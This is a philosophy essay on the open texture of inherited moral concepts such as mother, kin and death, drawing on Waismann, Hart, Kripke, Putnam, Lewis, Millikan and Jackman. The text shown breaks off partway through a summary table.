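# Open texture of ancestral moral concepts in novel modern cases

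## What is open texture, and which moral concepts count as ancestral?

A concept has open texture if a case nobody foresaw could always arise that the concept's existing use does not settle. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". In German he called it *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. The English phrase came from the philosopher William Kneale (Ogleznev 2022, *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*).

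Open texture matters to ethics because people formed their concepts of kin, death, person, harm and community in conditions where certain features almost always occurred together. For most of history, the woman who gave birth to a child had also supplied the egg. Medicine and communications technology have since separated such features. Simon Blackburn's *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*, quoted in Shapiro and Roberts's *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019), illustrates open texture with the word "mother". The word is not vague, but if one woman produces the ovum, another carries the foetus and a third rears the baby, Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother, though courts and families have had to ask.

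### Waismann's argument

Waismann was attacking a crude form of verificationism, the view that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking it. On that view, some finite set of observations should establish conclusively that there is a cat next door. Waismann imagines going into the next room, seeing the cat, touching it and making it purr. He then asks whether he should call the creature a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties if it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life in conditions where normal cats stay dead. Nothing in the way English speakers have used "cat" favours one description over the other, because they have never needed a rule for such cases.

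*Rethinking Hart* (Zeifert 2020) collects several more of these examples. A friend vanishes as one walks up to shake his hand, then reappears a few seconds later, solid to the touch. A substance passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new sort of radiation. A being looks, speaks and behaves like a man but is only one span tall. The first example resembles section 80 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, where a chair disappears and returns. Wittgenstein asks whether we have rules ready for such a case, and whether we miss them when we talk about chairs. We do not miss them. A word can have a good meaning without rules for every possible use, so open texture does not show that speakers have been careless.

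According to Ogleznev, Waismann holds that a more careful definition would not close the gap because no description of a physical thing is ever complete. Definitions are therefore incomplete, and so is verification. Waismann could describe his own right hand by its size, shape, colour, tissue, bone chemistry and cells, and there would always be more to add. People define gold in a way that distinguishes it from other metals and from alloys, because those are what they actually confuse it with, and they overlook the other respects in which they have left the concept undefined.

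The appeal to description is weaker than it looks, because endless description does not by itself produce doubtful cases. One can describe a coin forever without finding a detail that makes it doubtful whether the thing is a coin. Imocrante and Zanetti (2020), in *Why Open Texture?*, add that the appeal is circular if descriptions stay incomplete because the words in them are open-textured. They find a second argument in Waismann, based on the unspoken proviso that no disturbing factors are present, but it reduces to the first if the proviso is open-ended for the same reason. The case for open texture therefore rests on examples, each of which adds a detail that does create doubt, and anyone can invent more of them.

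Shapiro and Roberts offer an explanation that suits moral concepts better. Speakers rely on presuppositions about what they discuss, for instance that the woman who produces the ovum also carries the child, and the gap in a concept becomes apparent when a presupposition fails. They do not claim that every instance of open texture arises this way, but most of those that matter in ethics seem to.

Philosophers disagree about which concepts have open texture. Waismann held that most empirical concepts have it and that those of logic and mathematics do not. Vecht (2020), in *Open texture clarified*, argues that every concept has it except mathematical ones with an algebraic definition. Many philosophers, however, exempt words for natural kinds such as gold, because they think the nature of the substance determines whether the word applies, regardless of which cases speakers have thought of.

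Waismann was writing about empirical terms, but his reasoning seems to apply to some moral terms too. He counted "intelligent" as open-textured simply because no list of ways of behaving exhausts it, and "loyal" and "cruel" seem to qualify for the same reason. The philosopher Julius Kovesi built a theory of moral reasoning on the open texture of moral terms. A Stony Brook dissertation, *Open Textured Terms and the Place of Discretion in Law and Ethics* (1982), accepts that moral terms have this feature but objects that Kovesi's theory gives no concrete help in solving ethical problems, partly because it relies too heavily on moral similarity. The objection is serious because saying that a new case falls under an old concept if it is similar enough in morally relevant ways only restates the original question.

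### Other kinds of doubt

The concept closest to open texture is vagueness. A rich man who gives a beggar a penny is not generous, and one who gives away half his fortune is, but competent speakers hesitate about some gifts in between. We know the whole range in advance, so we can draw a line if we need one. Similarly, Shapiro and Roberts suggest that we might agree to call a man tall from 1.835 metres upwards. Waismann says that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the gap will be. In an example that Imocrante and Zanetti borrow from the philosopher Fenner Tanswell, even a rule that settled to the last hair who counts as bald would not settle whether a person with two heads, one of them hairless, is bald.

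Waismann blurred his own contrast between vagueness and open texture by calling open texture "something like possibility of vagueness". The label matters less than the difference between unclear cases on a familiar scale and cases people have never considered.

Ambiguity is easier to spot. In "It is wrong to kill the innocent", "the innocent" may mean people who are guilty of nothing or people who threaten nobody. A terrified conscript firing at the enemy is innocent only in the first sense. The speaker can remove the doubt by explaining which sense she meant. In a case of ignorance, we lack a fact about the world. If a man lies dead at the foot of the stairs, the question of whether this was murder has an answer even if nobody will ever learn whether his brother pushed him.

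Deep disagreement is harder to tell apart from open texture. Two people may know all the facts about an execution and use the word "just" the same way in everyday disputes, yet disagree about whether the execution was just. Their disagreement does not come from novelty, since executions are very old, and each thinks the other is mistaken. When a concept is open, neither answer is a mistake about what the concept already required. In practice, people rarely say which kind of dispute they are having, and a dispute over a new case can be as heated as a deep disagreement even when the concept leaves the answer open.

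### Undetermined, or only impossible to verify?

Waismann's examples mix an epistemic question with a semantic one. "Can I be certain that this is a cat?" is about what anyone can know, while "Shall I call this a cat?", asked when the giant creature is in plain view, is about what the word's meaning already determines. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticises Waismann for never satisfactorily separating the two. He adds that Waismann seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries and that he wrongly treats open texture as possible vagueness. Waismann had access to drafts of the *Investigations*, and one of his key examples derives closely from one of Wittgenstein's, which Ben-Yami considers more precise.

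Shapiro and Roberts read Waismann more generously. They advise against putting much weight on the language of verification and take his central claim to be that neither established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies. Ogleznev opposes this kind of reading. The legal philosopher Brian Bix held that open texture is not primarily about verification, but Ogleznev insists that the two are directly connected for Waismann.

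Ogleznev is probably right about the history, given the title and target of the paper. But a statement can resist verification without any open texture, as one of Waismann's own examples shows. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. On Waismann's view its concepts are closed, yet nobody can verify it by checking every number, because the numbers never end. Margalit's *Open Texture* remarked as early as 1979 that nobody defended complete verificationism any more, but the semantic idea first used against that view is still in use.

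The distinction matters in practice for moral concepts. If the inherited concept of death already applied, or already failed to apply, to a patient on a ventilator whose brain had stopped functioning, then a committee that ruled on the question was reporting an existing answer, correctly or incorrectly. If nothing had settled the question, the committee was making a decision and owed people a different kind of reason.

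### Hart's park

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. He used it first in a lecture at Harvard and then in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (Hart, 1961). Cars, buses and motorcycles are plain cases. Bicycles, roller skates and aeroplanes share some features with the plain cases and lack others. Hart thinks that whoever applies the rule to these must ask whether they resemble the plain cases enough in relevant respects, and that the verdict is in effect a choice, though it need not be arbitrary.

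Hart gives two reasons why no legislator can avoid this. The first is ignorance of fact, since nobody can list all the combinations of circumstances the future may bring. The second is what he calls indeterminacy of aim. The people who made the rule had decided that quiet in the park was worth excluding cars, but not whether it was worth disappointing a child with an electric toy car, because that question had not come up. When it does, they or a judge must weigh the quiet against the child's pleasure, which settles the rule's aim on that point.

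Hart added this second reason, and it applies to values as much as to by-laws. A community may have cared about honouring mothers without ever having to consider whether it was honouring descent, pregnancy or care. The gap is then in what people wanted as well as in their vocabulary. Hart also explains why some rules leave few such gaps. A flat rule against killing works because very few circumstances change how we judge a killing, and we can state the exceptions, such as self-defence, fairly simply.

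The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought Hart was wrong about what makes a case plain. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asks about a group of patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it seems doubtful that a rule against vehicles in the park excludes it. According to Fuller, a rule looks easy to apply only where we can easily see its purpose. As Schauer (2008) summarises the dispute in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart held that rules have a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertainty, while Fuller held that the language of a rule could never determine an outcome by itself.

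The real case of *Garner v Burr* (1951), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* (2002) discusses, gives Fuller some support. A farmer had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it along a road behind his tractor, although the law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision, reasoning that Parliament had meant to protect road surfaces. Both courts knew what "vehicle" meant. Together, the truck and the coop suggest that whether a concept applies to a thing is a separate question from whether a rule that uses the concept should govern it.

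Scholars still disagree about whether Hart and Waismann were discussing the same phenomenon. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, says they were not, and blames the English translation for dropping the words "of concepts", which encouraged people to apply the phrase to rules. Zeifert sees a difference of degree, ranging from Hart's predictable surprises to Waismann's barely imaginable ones. The cases that are difficult for modern ethics fall between the two. Egg donation, for example, is now routine but would have seemed fantastical to a medieval canon lawyer.

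### Three senses of "ancestral concept"

A concept is ancestral relative to a new case if it took shape before the technology or institution that produced the case. The phrase "ancestral concept" can refer to quite different things, and people who argue about "our old concept of kinship" often switch between them.

The phrase "ancestral moral concept" may mean an evolved psychological mechanism that responds to observable cues, such as a face or a shared childhood home. Such a mechanism works without words, and psychologists study it by experiment. The phrase may also mean a concept shared by members of an earlier society, which historians and anthropologists recover from what those people said, did and punished. Or it may mean a word or legal category that later generations inherited, such as "mother" in a statute, which can long outlast the beliefs of those who coined it.

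If a couple adopt a baby girl and raise her with their own son, whether the two are brother and sister depends on the test applied. Edward Westermarck proposed in *The History of Human Marriage* (1891) that growing up together from early childhood makes people sexually averse to one another. If he was right, the evolved mechanism responds to these two as siblings. An earlier society that reckoned kinship strictly by descent would have denied that they were. English law treats the girl as the boy's sister when she inherits from him, but also allows her to marry him.

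So a claim that "the ancestral concept" covers a new case is incomplete until we know which of these it is about.

### Extension, sharpening and revision

The extension of a concept is everything to which it correctly applies. A case is determinate if there is a fact about whether the concept applies to it, even if nobody knows that fact. Imocrante and Zanetti adopt a stricter test from Shapiro. A thing is definitely an F if speakers' thoughts and practices determine conditions for being an F, and the facts about the thing determine that it meets them. If it is neither definitely an F nor definitely a non-F, whether it is an F is unsettled. The test's first condition is not neutral between theories of extension, because on some of them a concept's extension depends on more than speakers' thoughts and practices.

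The ordinary concept of an adult, for example, determinately excludes a child of five and determinately includes a healthy person of forty. It leaves cases around the late teens unsettled, but the law needs a definite age for voting and contracts. English law long set the age of majority at twenty-one, and Parliament lowered it to eighteen in the Family Law Reform Act of 1969. Both lines are admissible sharpenings, because each is more exact than the ordinary concept and agrees with it in every determinate case. In symbols, let D⁺ be the cases to which the old concept determinately applies and D⁻ those to which it determinately does not. A new concept with extension E is an admissible sharpening if E contains all of D⁺ and nothing from D⁻. A line at six or forty-five would be a revision, because it would reverse the answer in at least one determinate case.

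The determinate cases must include comparisons between people as well as single individuals. A statute that counted people of seventeen and twenty as adults, but not those of eighteen and nineteen, would classify a five-year-old and a forty-year-old correctly. But it would violate the settled principle that a birthday alone does not turn an adult back into a child. Shapiro, as Imocrante and Zanetti report him, applies the same requirement to speakers who sort 2,000 cards that shade from green into yellow. They may call the middle cards either color, but anyone who calls card 1,025 green must also call card 1,026 green, because it looks no different, or withdraw the first judgment.

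Sharpening a concept addresses its vagueness but does not reduce its open texture. If a drug held a child's body and brain at the age of twelve for thirty years, she would become an adult under the statute once she had lived enough years. The statute would not settle whether the older concept it was meant to sharpen applies to her, because no earlier case involved such a large gap between years lived and maturity. Imocrante and Zanetti reserve the word "expansion" for a decision to apply a concept to things outside its original domain, as mathematicians did when they extended "number" from the positive integers to fractions, negatives and imaginary numbers. An expansion can also be consistent with every determinate case.

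People often disagree about whether a given decision does respect them. Suppose a judge rules that a child's mother is the woman who gave birth, not the one who supplied the egg. If the inherited concept left the case open, the judge has sharpened it. If it already applied only to the genetic mother, she has revised it, and if it already applied only to the birth mother, she has reported it. The ruling would be worded the same way in all three cases, so to know what she has done, we would have to know whether the old concept already settled the case, and in whose favor.

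## What could settle how an old concept applies to a case nobody had met?

A concept can settle a case in advance only if something fixes its extension beyond the cases its users have met. Philosophers have proposed that this could be the dispositions of speakers, the underlying nature of the things they first named, the naturalness of the candidate meanings, biological function, or how later speakers use the word. They developed most of these theories using words like "water" and "plus". That is an advantage, because we can judge the theories with less at stake than if the examples were moral concepts.

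### Speakers' dispositions

One theory is that a word applies to whatever its speakers are disposed to apply it to. A girl who has learned "dog" from a few terriers will also call a Great Dane a dog, so her disposition already covers animals she has never seen. The theory works well for the most common kind of new case, where every competent speaker would give the same answer without hesitation.

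Saul Kripke attacked it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines a person who has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Her earlier sums fit quus exactly as well as they fit addition, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 rather than 5 the answer that matches what she meant. She could recall a rule from school, such as counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

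A defender of dispositions will say that the speaker was disposed to answer 125 before she ever met the sum. Kripke replies that human dispositions are finite. Sud's *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* illustrates this with numbers so large that nobody could utter a sentence about them. We have no dispositions towards such sentences, so our dispositions fit addition no better than "quaddition", a function that matches addition except that it yields 5 for extremely large numbers. People also have dispositions to make mistakes. If a man regularly forgets to carry, the dispositional theory implies that he is correctly computing some other function, when he is obviously adding badly. What he means by "plus" should also bear on what he ought to answer, but his dispositions only let us predict what he will answer.

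The usual reply is to idealise. On the version Sud describes, what we mean depends on how we would use our words if we were perfectly rational and able to utter any sentence. Kripke anticipated something like this and objected that we cannot say which changes would turn the woman into an ideal adder, rather than an ideal quadder, unless we already know that she means addition. *Meaning in time* (Reinikainen 2022) holds that the challenge is insoluble for only one kind of theory of meaning.

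Kripke also found a "sceptical solution" in Wittgenstein. On this view, no fact about the woman makes it true that she means addition, but we may say she does as long as her answers agree with ours. Reinikainen (2024), in *Kripke against Kripkenstein*, argues that Kripke himself rejected this solution.

The sceptic's doubt is too general to help with egg donation or ventilators. If it were right, there would be no fact about whether "mother" applied to anybody. The sceptic's example, 68 + 57, is also one that nobody seriously hesitates over. A more useful example would be one where competent speakers could go either way.

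### The islanders and the aeroplane

In "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), Mark Wilson describes an isolated people who will call an aeroplane a bird if the first one they see is flying, but not if the first one they find has crashed. Jackman (1999) adapts the story in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*. On his island, birds are the only things that fly. The islanders, whom he calls Druids, have a word "ave" for them, and believe both that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things.

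An islander called Edwin sees an aeroplane overhead and calls it an ave, since it flies. When it lands and he finds that it is a machine, he concludes that not all aves are alive. In a second version, he first sees an aeroplane on the ground and says it is not an ave, since it is not alive. When it takes off, he concludes that aves are not the only things that fly. In both versions he thinks he is using "ave" as he always has. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?*, a critical discussion of the case, adds a wreck that Edwin at first takes for a newly built house. When he finds that it is not made of wood, he gives up his belief that all houses are wooden.

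Edwin's earlier beliefs cannot settle whether the aeroplane is an ave, because either meaning of "ave" makes one of them true and the other false. If "ave" meant *bird*, he was right that all aves are alive but wrong that only aves can fly, since there were aeroplanes elsewhere in the world. If it meant *flying thing*, he was wrong that all aves are alive but right that only aves can fly. The outcome depends on which belief he happens to use first. Once he has called the aeroplane an ave, or refused to, that judgment is one of the things he holds fixed when he notices the conflict.

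The island's history before the first aeroplane is the same in both versions, including its birds and the islanders' habits of speech and dispositions. If their concept already had an answer, it had the same answer in both. But the islanders reach opposite verdicts, so in one version they would have to be wrong about their own word. The only thing separating the two groups is where the aeroplane was when somebody first saw it, and nothing in their earlier use gives us a reason to think either group is the mistaken one. It is more plausible that the concept had no answer.

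Order dependence does not prove that there was no prior answer. Two juries might hear the same evidence in different orders and reach opposite verdicts about a burglary, although there is a fact about who broke in. But a clear recording of the burglar's face would lead both juries to the same verdict. Edwin, by contrast, ends up knowing in both versions that aeroplanes fly and are not alive, and no further fact about aeroplanes would change his mind. Order dependence counts heavily against a prior answer when the disagreement would remain even with full information and neither side has made a mistake by its own standards.

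The story is a particular problem for the dispositional theory. Before any aeroplane arrives, Edwin is disposed both to call it an ave if he first sees it in the air and to deny that it is one if he first sees it on the ground. Idealising him does not help, because he is equally rational in both versions of the story. Motherhood after egg donation could easily have the same structure, if people's views depend on which sort of dispute they heard about first.

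Anyone who still believes in a prior answer must therefore look for something besides the islanders' habits that would make one group wrong.

### Natural kinds

Kripke and Hilary Putnam thought that facts about the world largely settle what words like "water" and "gold" apply to. Speakers pick out some samples and intend the word to apply to anything of the same kind, whether or not they know what makes it that kind. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, which he abbreviates to XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and in 1750 no chemist could have told the two apart. Putnam holds that an English speaker who called a glass of XYZ "water" in 1750 would still have been wrong, because his word already applied only to the kind of stuff that filled the rivers on Earth.

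If Putnam is right, a concept can apply to a case, or fail to, even when its users have no way to tell which. Iron pyrites was never gold, even when prospectors mistook it for gold. The theory works best where the samples share a hidden structure that explains their visible features and speakers care about that structure. Among the concepts that matter in ethics, death looks like the best candidate, since dying is a biological process that people observed long before they understood it.

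The main difficulty is that any sample belongs to many kinds. A glass of water is a sample of H₂O, but also of liquid and of hydrogen compounds. Defenders reply that speakers' intentions narrow the options, because speakers meant the kind that explains why the stuff quenches thirst, boils and freezes as it does. Joseph LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that these intentions often do not narrow the options enough, so scientists who seem to be discovering a boundary are deciding where it falls.

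One of LaPorte's examples is heavy water, whose molecules contain deuterium, an isotope of hydrogen with an extra neutron, in place of ordinary hydrogen. It is about a tenth denser than ordinary water, freezes at nearly 4 °C, and kills animals if it replaces enough of the water in their bodies. Chemists count it as a kind of water. On LaPorte's view, they could have excluded it without being mistaken about what "water" meant in 1750, because nothing earlier speakers had done determined whether the word covered H₂O with any isotope of hydrogen or only with the ordinary one. Some gem names are limited to one colour of a mineral and others are not. Ruby and sapphire are both corundum, but blue corundum is not called ruby, whereas topaz can be yellow, blue or colourless.

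The history of gold suggests that the order of events matters outside philosophers' island thought experiments too. Jackman (2020) writes in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use* that before modern chemistry, platinum passed the standard tests for gold, such as being malleable and dissolving in aqua regia. When chemists learned to tell the metals apart in the eighteenth century, platinum made up only a tiny share of what people had been calling gold, so they decided it had been mistaken for gold. In the 1920s, prospectors found large deposits of platinum in the Bushveld Complex in South Africa. Jackman thinks that if that platinum had entered circulation before the new tests, both metals might have counted as types of gold, just as nephrite and jadeite both count as jade.

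Putnam could answer that people in this other history would have changed the meaning of "gold", or would have been wrong about platinum. That answer is not absurd for gold, since nearly all the original samples were of one element. But it is hard to say the same about heavy water. Natural kinds probably fix some boundaries in advance, such as the one between gold and pyrites, and leave others for people to draw later.

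Richard Boyd extended this approach to ethics in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988). He argued that some kinds are defined by a cluster of features that some mechanism tends to keep together, rather than by a single hidden essence. The features of a species, for example, are kept together by common descent and interbreeding. Boyd thought moral goodness was such a kind, and he accepted that these kinds have unclear instances that no further discovery would settle. His theory therefore gives us a reason to expect unclear cases where modern technology has produced them. When a clinic interrupts a mechanism that has kept several features together, such as mammalian reproduction, an individual with only some of those features may be neither clearly inside the kind nor clearly outside it.

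### Reference magnetism

David Lewis suggested another way for the world to fix what words mean, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) and "Putnam's Paradox" (1984). Putnam's paradox is that we can change what every word refers to without changing whether any sentence is true. If we swap the dog Fido with the number 2, "Fido" refers to 2, and "dog" applies to 2 and to every dog except Fido. "Fido is a dog" is still true. If we make the same swap for every other word, all the other true sentences stay true, so the truth of what people say cannot be the only thing that makes "dog" apply to dogs.

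Lewis's remedy was that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities among things. Green is more natural than grue, a property invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Reference magnetism, as Sud defines it, is the view that the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best combines fitting speakers' dispositions with assigning natural meanings to their basic words. Being a dog is more natural than being either the number 2 or a dog other than Fido, and addition is more natural than quaddition, so the theory could answer Kripke's sceptic as well as Putnam. It is doubtful that Lewis himself believed it. Sud is persuaded by Wolfgang Schwarz's argument that Lewis offered the view only to people who shared certain of Putnam's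 assumptions.

This theory works best when two possible meanings fit a word's past use equally well. *Bird* and *flying thing* fit the islanders' earlier use of "ave" equally well, but birds share a common descent and an anatomy, while birds, aeroplanes and kites have little in common apart from being in the air. On this theory, then, "ave" meant *bird*, and the islanders who called the aeroplane an ave were wrong. Suppose they go on calling aeroplanes aves for two hundred years. At some point *flying thing* must fit their use so much better than *bird* that this outweighs its being a less natural category, and the word will have changed its meaning, but nobody has worked out how much better the fit has to be. A defender can fairly reply that this makes the time of the change vague but does not affect whether the islanders were wrong on the day they first saw an aeroplane.

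Both candidate meanings of a moral concept may be equally natural. Giving birth to a child and supplying the egg are both biological relations, and it is hard to see why either should be the more natural meaning of "mother". Some philosophers have hoped that moral properties could settle the meaning. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" much as we do, to guide and criticise action, but apply it on the basis of a different natural property. They thought we would regard these people as disagreeing with us about what is right, not as talking about something else. Mark van Roojen proposed in 2006 that both words could refer to the same sufficiently natural moral property. This would work if such a property exists independently of how anyone uses moral words, but that is at least as controversial as the question of what settles the new cases.

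### Biological function

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander start from the functions that natural selection has given to parts of living things. The function of a heart is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because hearts spread by pumping blood. A heart that fails to pump still has that function. Millikan and Neander argue that what a brain state represents likewise depends on the function of the mechanisms that produce or use it. This explains error much better than dispositions do, since a mechanism can regularly do something it was not selected to do.

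The standard example is a frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported nerve fibres in the frog's eye that respond to small dark objects moving across its field of vision. A frog will snap at a fly or a pellet rolled past it, but it will starve among motionless dead flies. In the ponds where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were nearly always flies, which were food. So does the signal mean *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*?

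Jerry Fodor objected that selection cannot settle this. The frogs that snapped at flies were the same frogs that snapped at small dark moving things, and they ate equally well under either description. Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* answers part of this objection. He describes a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through a series of sieves. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because their colour does not affect whether they get through. Similarly, the frog's ancestors benefited from their prey because it was nourishing, not because it belonged to the biological category of flies.

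The answer is only partial because more than one property of the prey mattered. The detector responded to prey because it was small, dark and moving, but the frog survived because the prey was nourishing. Millikan argues that the signal means food, because the systems that use it do their job only when there is something to eat. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Neander argues from the detector's job within the frog's visual system that the signal means something small, dark and moving. On her view, the frog has seen the pellet correctly and is merely unlucky. They can agree about every event in the frog's evolution and still disagree about what the signal means, just as the two Edwins can agree about aeroplanes.

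In the 1990s, the anthropologist Dan Sperber distinguished between the proper and actual domains of a mental mechanism. The *proper domain* is the information that it is the mechanism's function to process, and the *actual domain* is everything in the environment that satisfies its input conditions. Human faces belong to the proper domain of our capacity to recognise faces, while masks, portraits and caricatures belong only to its actual domain. If growing up together makes people averse to each other as sexual partners, as Westermarck proposed, then an adopted sister belongs to the actual domain of the mechanism behind that aversion. Whether she also belongs to its proper domain depends on how we describe the mechanism's function. On Millikan's approach, the function is to prevent inbreeding, because that is why the mechanism spread, so she is outside the proper domain. Neander's approach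 would seem to describe the function as simply responding to childhood companions, which would put her inside it. Saying that a modern case has "tricked" an evolved mechanism therefore assumes one description of the mechanism's function.

On Millikan's theory, words have functions of their own, so what a word applies to need not depend on what helped genes to spread. A word stays in use because it does something useful for the people who say it and the people who hear it. If the islanders kept "ave" because it helped them find eggs and meat, an aeroplane is not an ave. If they kept it because a shout of "ave!" made people look up, there is a better case for including aeroplanes. If it helped in both ways, its history doesn't settle whether an aeroplane is an ave.

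### Later use

Jackman accepts that nothing up to the first sighting settles what "ave" means, but he denies that its meaning was therefore indeterminate. His view, temporal externalism, is that what people mean can depend partly on how they and their successors later use the word. He presents it as an extension of earlier views that made meaning depend on past use (Kripke), the physical environment (Putnam) and the surrounding community (Tyler Burge). Jackman argues that if our words belong to a practice that extends into the past, it would be arbitrary to say that the practice ends with what we have just said.

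His real example concerns zebras. By his account, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" around 1820 for a type that lived in Kenya, and a few years later "Chapman's zebra" for a different-looking type in what is now Zimbabwe. They later found that the two interbred near the Zambezi and shaded gradually into each other, so they treated both as races of one species. If they had explored the Zambezi before Zimbabwe, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. The Kenyan animals have striped feet and those in Zimbabwe do not. So a naturalist's claim in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet was true given the actual order of exploration, but would have been false if the order had been reversed.

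Not every later use can be read back in this way. Jackman requires that a way of making a word's use consistent preserve enough of its users' firmly held beliefs, and that no rival preserve significantly more. *Bird* and *flying thing* both meet these conditions, but if the islanders' grandchildren came to use the word for canoes, that would not make it true that Edwin had always been talking about canoes.

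Jackman argues that this dependence on later usage is not causal, in reply to the objection that the future cannot change the past. When he said in 1995 that Clinton would be re-elected in 1996, the election made his claim true without having any effect on 1995. Later usage likewise has no effect on the past in the zebra case. It determines only which claim the naturalist made, and that claim is still true because the Kenyan animals have striped feet.

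Jessica Brown makes the better objection that we do not treat future usage as an authority on what we mean now. Jackman replies in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* (2005) by separating two reasons why usage changes. People stopped calling whales fish because they learned something about whales, and the new usage was better. "Zipper" went from brand name to general word because the brand was so successful, and nobody who kept the old usage would have believed anything false. Jackman says we would defer to the first sort of change. If he learned that scientists three years from now will no longer classify a certain substance as a protein, he would suspect that it is not a protein today.

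This works for the protein, but it does not seem to work for Edwin. Consistency requires him to give up one of his two beliefs, but it gives him no reason to give up one rather than the other. His choice depends on where the aeroplane was, and that is no better a justification than the success of a brand.

Jackman gives a sharper variation in *Temporal Externalism, Normativity and Use*. Two groups of aliens might have visited Earth in 1600. One would have translated "gold" as *gold*, and the other as *gold or platinum*. Whichever arrived first would have merged its way of speaking with ours, making its own translation correct. This seems harmless with metals, but it is less comfortable to suppose that a colonial court could make its translation of the local word for "kin" correct just by arriving first.

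Gary Ebbs argues that, because of open texture, new cases can always turn up to which a word's past use could be extended in more than one way. If meanings must be completely determinate, future use will therefore never make them so. Jackman answers that determinacy is a practical commitment rather than a description. Someone who tells his wife that he will bring home some milk commits himself to making that true. Similarly, speakers commit themselves to deciding how a word applies to each new case as it arises, and to reading that decision back into what they said before.

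Other critics ask what now ties Edwin to his future. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* argues that he would need a stable background belief about "ave" that allows for events he cannot foresee, and that nobody has explained how he could have one. In *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019), Jussi Haukioja relies on dispositions instead. Speakers may be disposed to re-evaluate what they have said in light of how their community later uses the word, and he thinks this makes temporal externalism true of some natural kind terms. His version is easier to believe, but it makes the authority of later usage depend on how people are disposed to speak now.

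Even if temporal externalism is true, it offers little help to someone who has to decide a new case. Jackman says that if the future is open, the meaning "Grant's zebra" had in 1820 was not yet settled at the time, although it is settled now. A judge who faces an unprecedented dispute about motherhood is in the same position as the naturalists in 1820. She cannot look up the later usage that would make her ruling correct, and her ruling is itself part of that usage.

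### Partial denotation

Hartry Field drew the opposite conclusion from a similar case in "Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference" (1973). His example is the word "mass" as physicists used it before Einstein. Newtonian physicists believed that a body's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity, and also that its mass is the same for every observer. In special relativity no single quantity satisfies both beliefs. There is rest mass, *m*₀, which is the same for every observer, and there is relativistic mass, which increases with speed:

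*m*ᵣ = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light. Momentum equals relativistic mass multiplied by velocity. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 1.25 times rest mass. For an airliner at 250 metres per second, the two differ by about one part in three trillion. No measurement Newton could make would have distinguished relativistic mass from rest mass.

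Field thinks it would be arbitrary to say that Newton was really referring to rest mass or to relativistic mass. He says that Newton's word "mass" *partially denoted* each of them. A sentence of Newton's is true if it is true on both readings of "mass", false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true. "The mass of a body is the same for every observer" is neither true nor false, because it holds only for rest mass. The two readings are admissible sharpenings of the old concept, and physicists today have mostly adopted the rest-mass reading.

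The same method applies to the island case. Before the aeroplane came, "gulls are aves" was true, "canoes are aves" was false, and "aeroplanes are aves" was neither true nor false.

Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, describes a mathematical concept with the same history as "ave" and "mass". Mathematicians had two principles for comparing the sizes of collections. One was Euclid's principle that a part is smaller than the whole, and the other was that two collections are the same size if we can pair off their members one to one. The principles are compatible for finite collections but can conflict for infinite ones. For example, the even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, yet we can pair each whole number with its double. Mathematicians since Georg Cantor have kept the pairing principle. Paolo Mancosu has shown that a consistent theory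 can keep Euclid's principle instead, though Shapiro finds such a theory much less elegant.

Jackman emphasises a problem with Field's view. We constantly use our own words to report what our predecessors believed. If Newton's "mass" did not mean what ours does, it is not strictly accurate to say that Newton believed the mass of a body to be constant. This problem seems tolerable. Historians already add a qualification when it matters, and with moral concepts it is better to do so than to attribute to our predecessors a position on a question they never had the chance to consider.

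### Five theories and one aeroplane

The table applies each theory to the islanders just before the first aeroplane arrives.

| Theory | What fixes the extension of "ave" | Was an aeroplane already an ave? |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers' dispositions | How the islanders would apply the word | Unsettled, because they would say yes if they first saw it flying and no if they first saw it on the ground |
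| Natural kinds | The nature common to the birds they first named | No, if they intended to name a kind of animal; otherwise unsettled |
| Reference magnetism | The best combination of fit and naturalness | No, because *bird* fits their use equally well and is more natural |
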